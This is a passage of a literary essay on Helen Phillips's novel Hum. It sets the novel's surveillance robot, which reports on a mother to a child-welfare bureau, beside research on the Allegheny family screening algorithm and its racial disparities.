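4. The call screener sees the result as a score from 1 to 20 and considers it alongside the caller's allegation. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrules them.

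The county's tool helps decide which families to visit, but the caseworker who makes the visit does not see the score. In *Hum*, by contrast, a single hum visits the home, gathers the evidence and reports on the mother.

Critics object first that the model predicts removal, which is a decision by the county and the courts and an imperfect measure of neglect. If officials used to remove children too readily from certain kinds of families, a model trained on those decisions will rate similar families as risky. A 2020 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* by Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the tool, found that children with high scores had more hospital visits for injuries than children with low ones. The score evidently measures some real danger, though it could still exaggerate the danger in particular families.

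Even a useful score will flag many families who pose no danger. Suppose the county receives reports about 1,000 children and would eventually remove 100 of them. If a tool flags 200 children, including 60 of those 100, it has found three times as many as picking 200 names at random would on average. It has also flagged 140 children the county would not remove and missed 40 it would.

The records are uneven. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that the Allegheny tool treats parenting while poor as poor parenting. The county can search the records of a mother who goes to a public clinic for depression, but not those of a mother who pays a private therapist. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues added in *The Devil Is in the Details* (2023) that some of the tool's inputs record whether a person has ever been in jail or in certain other county systems,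 a history that a parent cannot change.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about white children. The gap in the screeners' actual decisions was 9 points. Screeners often disagreed with the score, partly because they knew about the allegation itself, which the algorithm did not use.

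A technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores for a time. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

The best evidence in favor of such tools comes from a randomized trial in Colorado. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills (2022) compared workers' decisions about reported children when they had an algorithm's score and when they did not. When workers had the score, children's hospitalizations for injuries fell by about a third, and racial disparities narrowed. The workers seem to have used the score as one more piece of information rather than obeying it, which left them freer to concentrate on other details of the report. Not every agency has been persuaded. In 2022, Oregon stopped using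 a tool inspired by Allegheny's.

Both the Allegheny algorithm and the people who watched May's video judged families on partial records. One possible remedy is to have a person with more information check the result, as the screeners did. The hum chooses another, which is to collect more data until the record is complete enough to be fair.

### The portrait

Lu and Sy build a fort from every sheet and cushion in the apartment. The hum returns, the children are thrilled, and the whole family crawls inside with it. The hum displays a campfire on its torso and plays the sound of gentle breathing. Then it shows them "possible futures", which include Lu as a teenager with blue-streaked hair, Sy as a man walking past burnt trees, wind turbines on top of skyscrapers and a tornado lifting a car.

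The hum tells May that it has used all the data it has gathered to make a portrait of her, which it calls "an empathy machine", and that it has already sent the portrait to the Bureau. It assures her that she is fine, then has to explain that it doesn't mean she must pay a fine. It tells the family to notice what they have. Then the campfire disappears and the hum's face goes dark. Sy, close to tears, asks whether the hum is dying, and Lu says no.

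Some readers see this as an act of mercy by a machine. The Los Angeles Times calls the hums the "kindest, sanest creatures" in the novel, and Lewis finds hope in the "nascent humanity growing in technology". The plot supports this reading. A short video with thirteen million views had made May out to be a monster, but the hum looked at the rest of her life before judging her. Phillips also told Schwartz that the hums are designed to keep their conversations free of friction, but that the hum changes a little in this respect during the book. For once, a hum seems close to the AI Phillips wished for, one that is wise and has nothing to sell.

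The hum that never mentions a product still has an agenda, because it works for the Bureau. Phillips's wish concerns marketing and "other sorts of agendas", and the second matters more here. A hum that wants to sell May face cream can cost her some money, but the Bureau's hum could have led to her losing her children.

The mercy also depends on surveillance that May never freely chose. To show that the video was misleading, the hum used far more footage and data than the video contained. It sent the portrait before May had seen it, so she had no chance to correct a mistake. The same procedure could have produced a portrait of an unfit mother, and the family would have welcomed the hum just as gladly when it came to the door. Nobody in the fort asks it to delete anything. The Webbs have learned, correctly, that a machine with all their data may be kinder than strangers with a little of it,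 but this also gives them a strong reason to let the machine have everything.

Other critics think the novel avoids the problem it raises. The New Zealand Herald calls the resolution "clunky" and says that Phillips reaches a happy-ish ending by hiding the awfulness again. Richard Cytowic, in the New York Journal of Books, complains that the book "promises high stakes, and then fails to deliver", and does nothing to clarify whether technology is a poison or a remedy. Zutter mostly welcomes the ambiguity but wanted a little more resolution.

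They have a point about the plot. The Bureau's case ends because the hum decides that May is fine, not because of anything she does in the fort. She still has no job, and the money from her face will run out. "Notice what you have" is decent advice, but it is easy for a government agency to say that to a family that is short of rent.

In an author interview published by Simon & Schuster, Phillips says she rewrote the ending countless times to achieve "a carefully calibrated ambiguity". She sees the hums as occupying a gray area, since they are instruments of advertising and surveillance but also have wisdom to offer. She told Doug Gordon of Wisconsin Public Radio that their name has the same two sides, suggesting both the noise of machines that nobody can switch off and a parent humming a lullaby. In the novel's epigraph, the Renaissance physician Paracelsus says that everything contains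 poison and that the dose determines whether it harms or heals.

The idea of a dose fits Phillips's own habit of putting her phone away for part of the day, but it fits May less well because she has little control over how much technology she uses. Her children must wear the bunnies, quiet costs money, and when she went without technology for three days, the Bureau opened a file on her.

Ambiguity suits the hum better than the family's finances, because readers can reasonably disagree about whether the hum cares for May but not about whether the rent is unpaid. This did not trouble most reviewers. Kirkus Reviews gave the novel a starred review and praised its portrayal of family love as a balm in a world out of control, while Publishers Weekly called the book a "chilling vision" that resembles the present. Both descriptions fit the scene in the fort. The hum's mercy is real, but the most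 convincing reading is that it makes total surveillance welcome, because the Webbs have every reason to be grateful.

The epilogue, in which May watches the portrait, supports this reading but does not quite settle it. In the novel's first sentence, she "tried not to flinch" as the needle neared her eye, but in the portrait she "did not flinch". Perhaps May has simply become calmer. But one would also expect this difference between her own account and a machine's record, since a camera can show that she kept still but not how hard she was trying.
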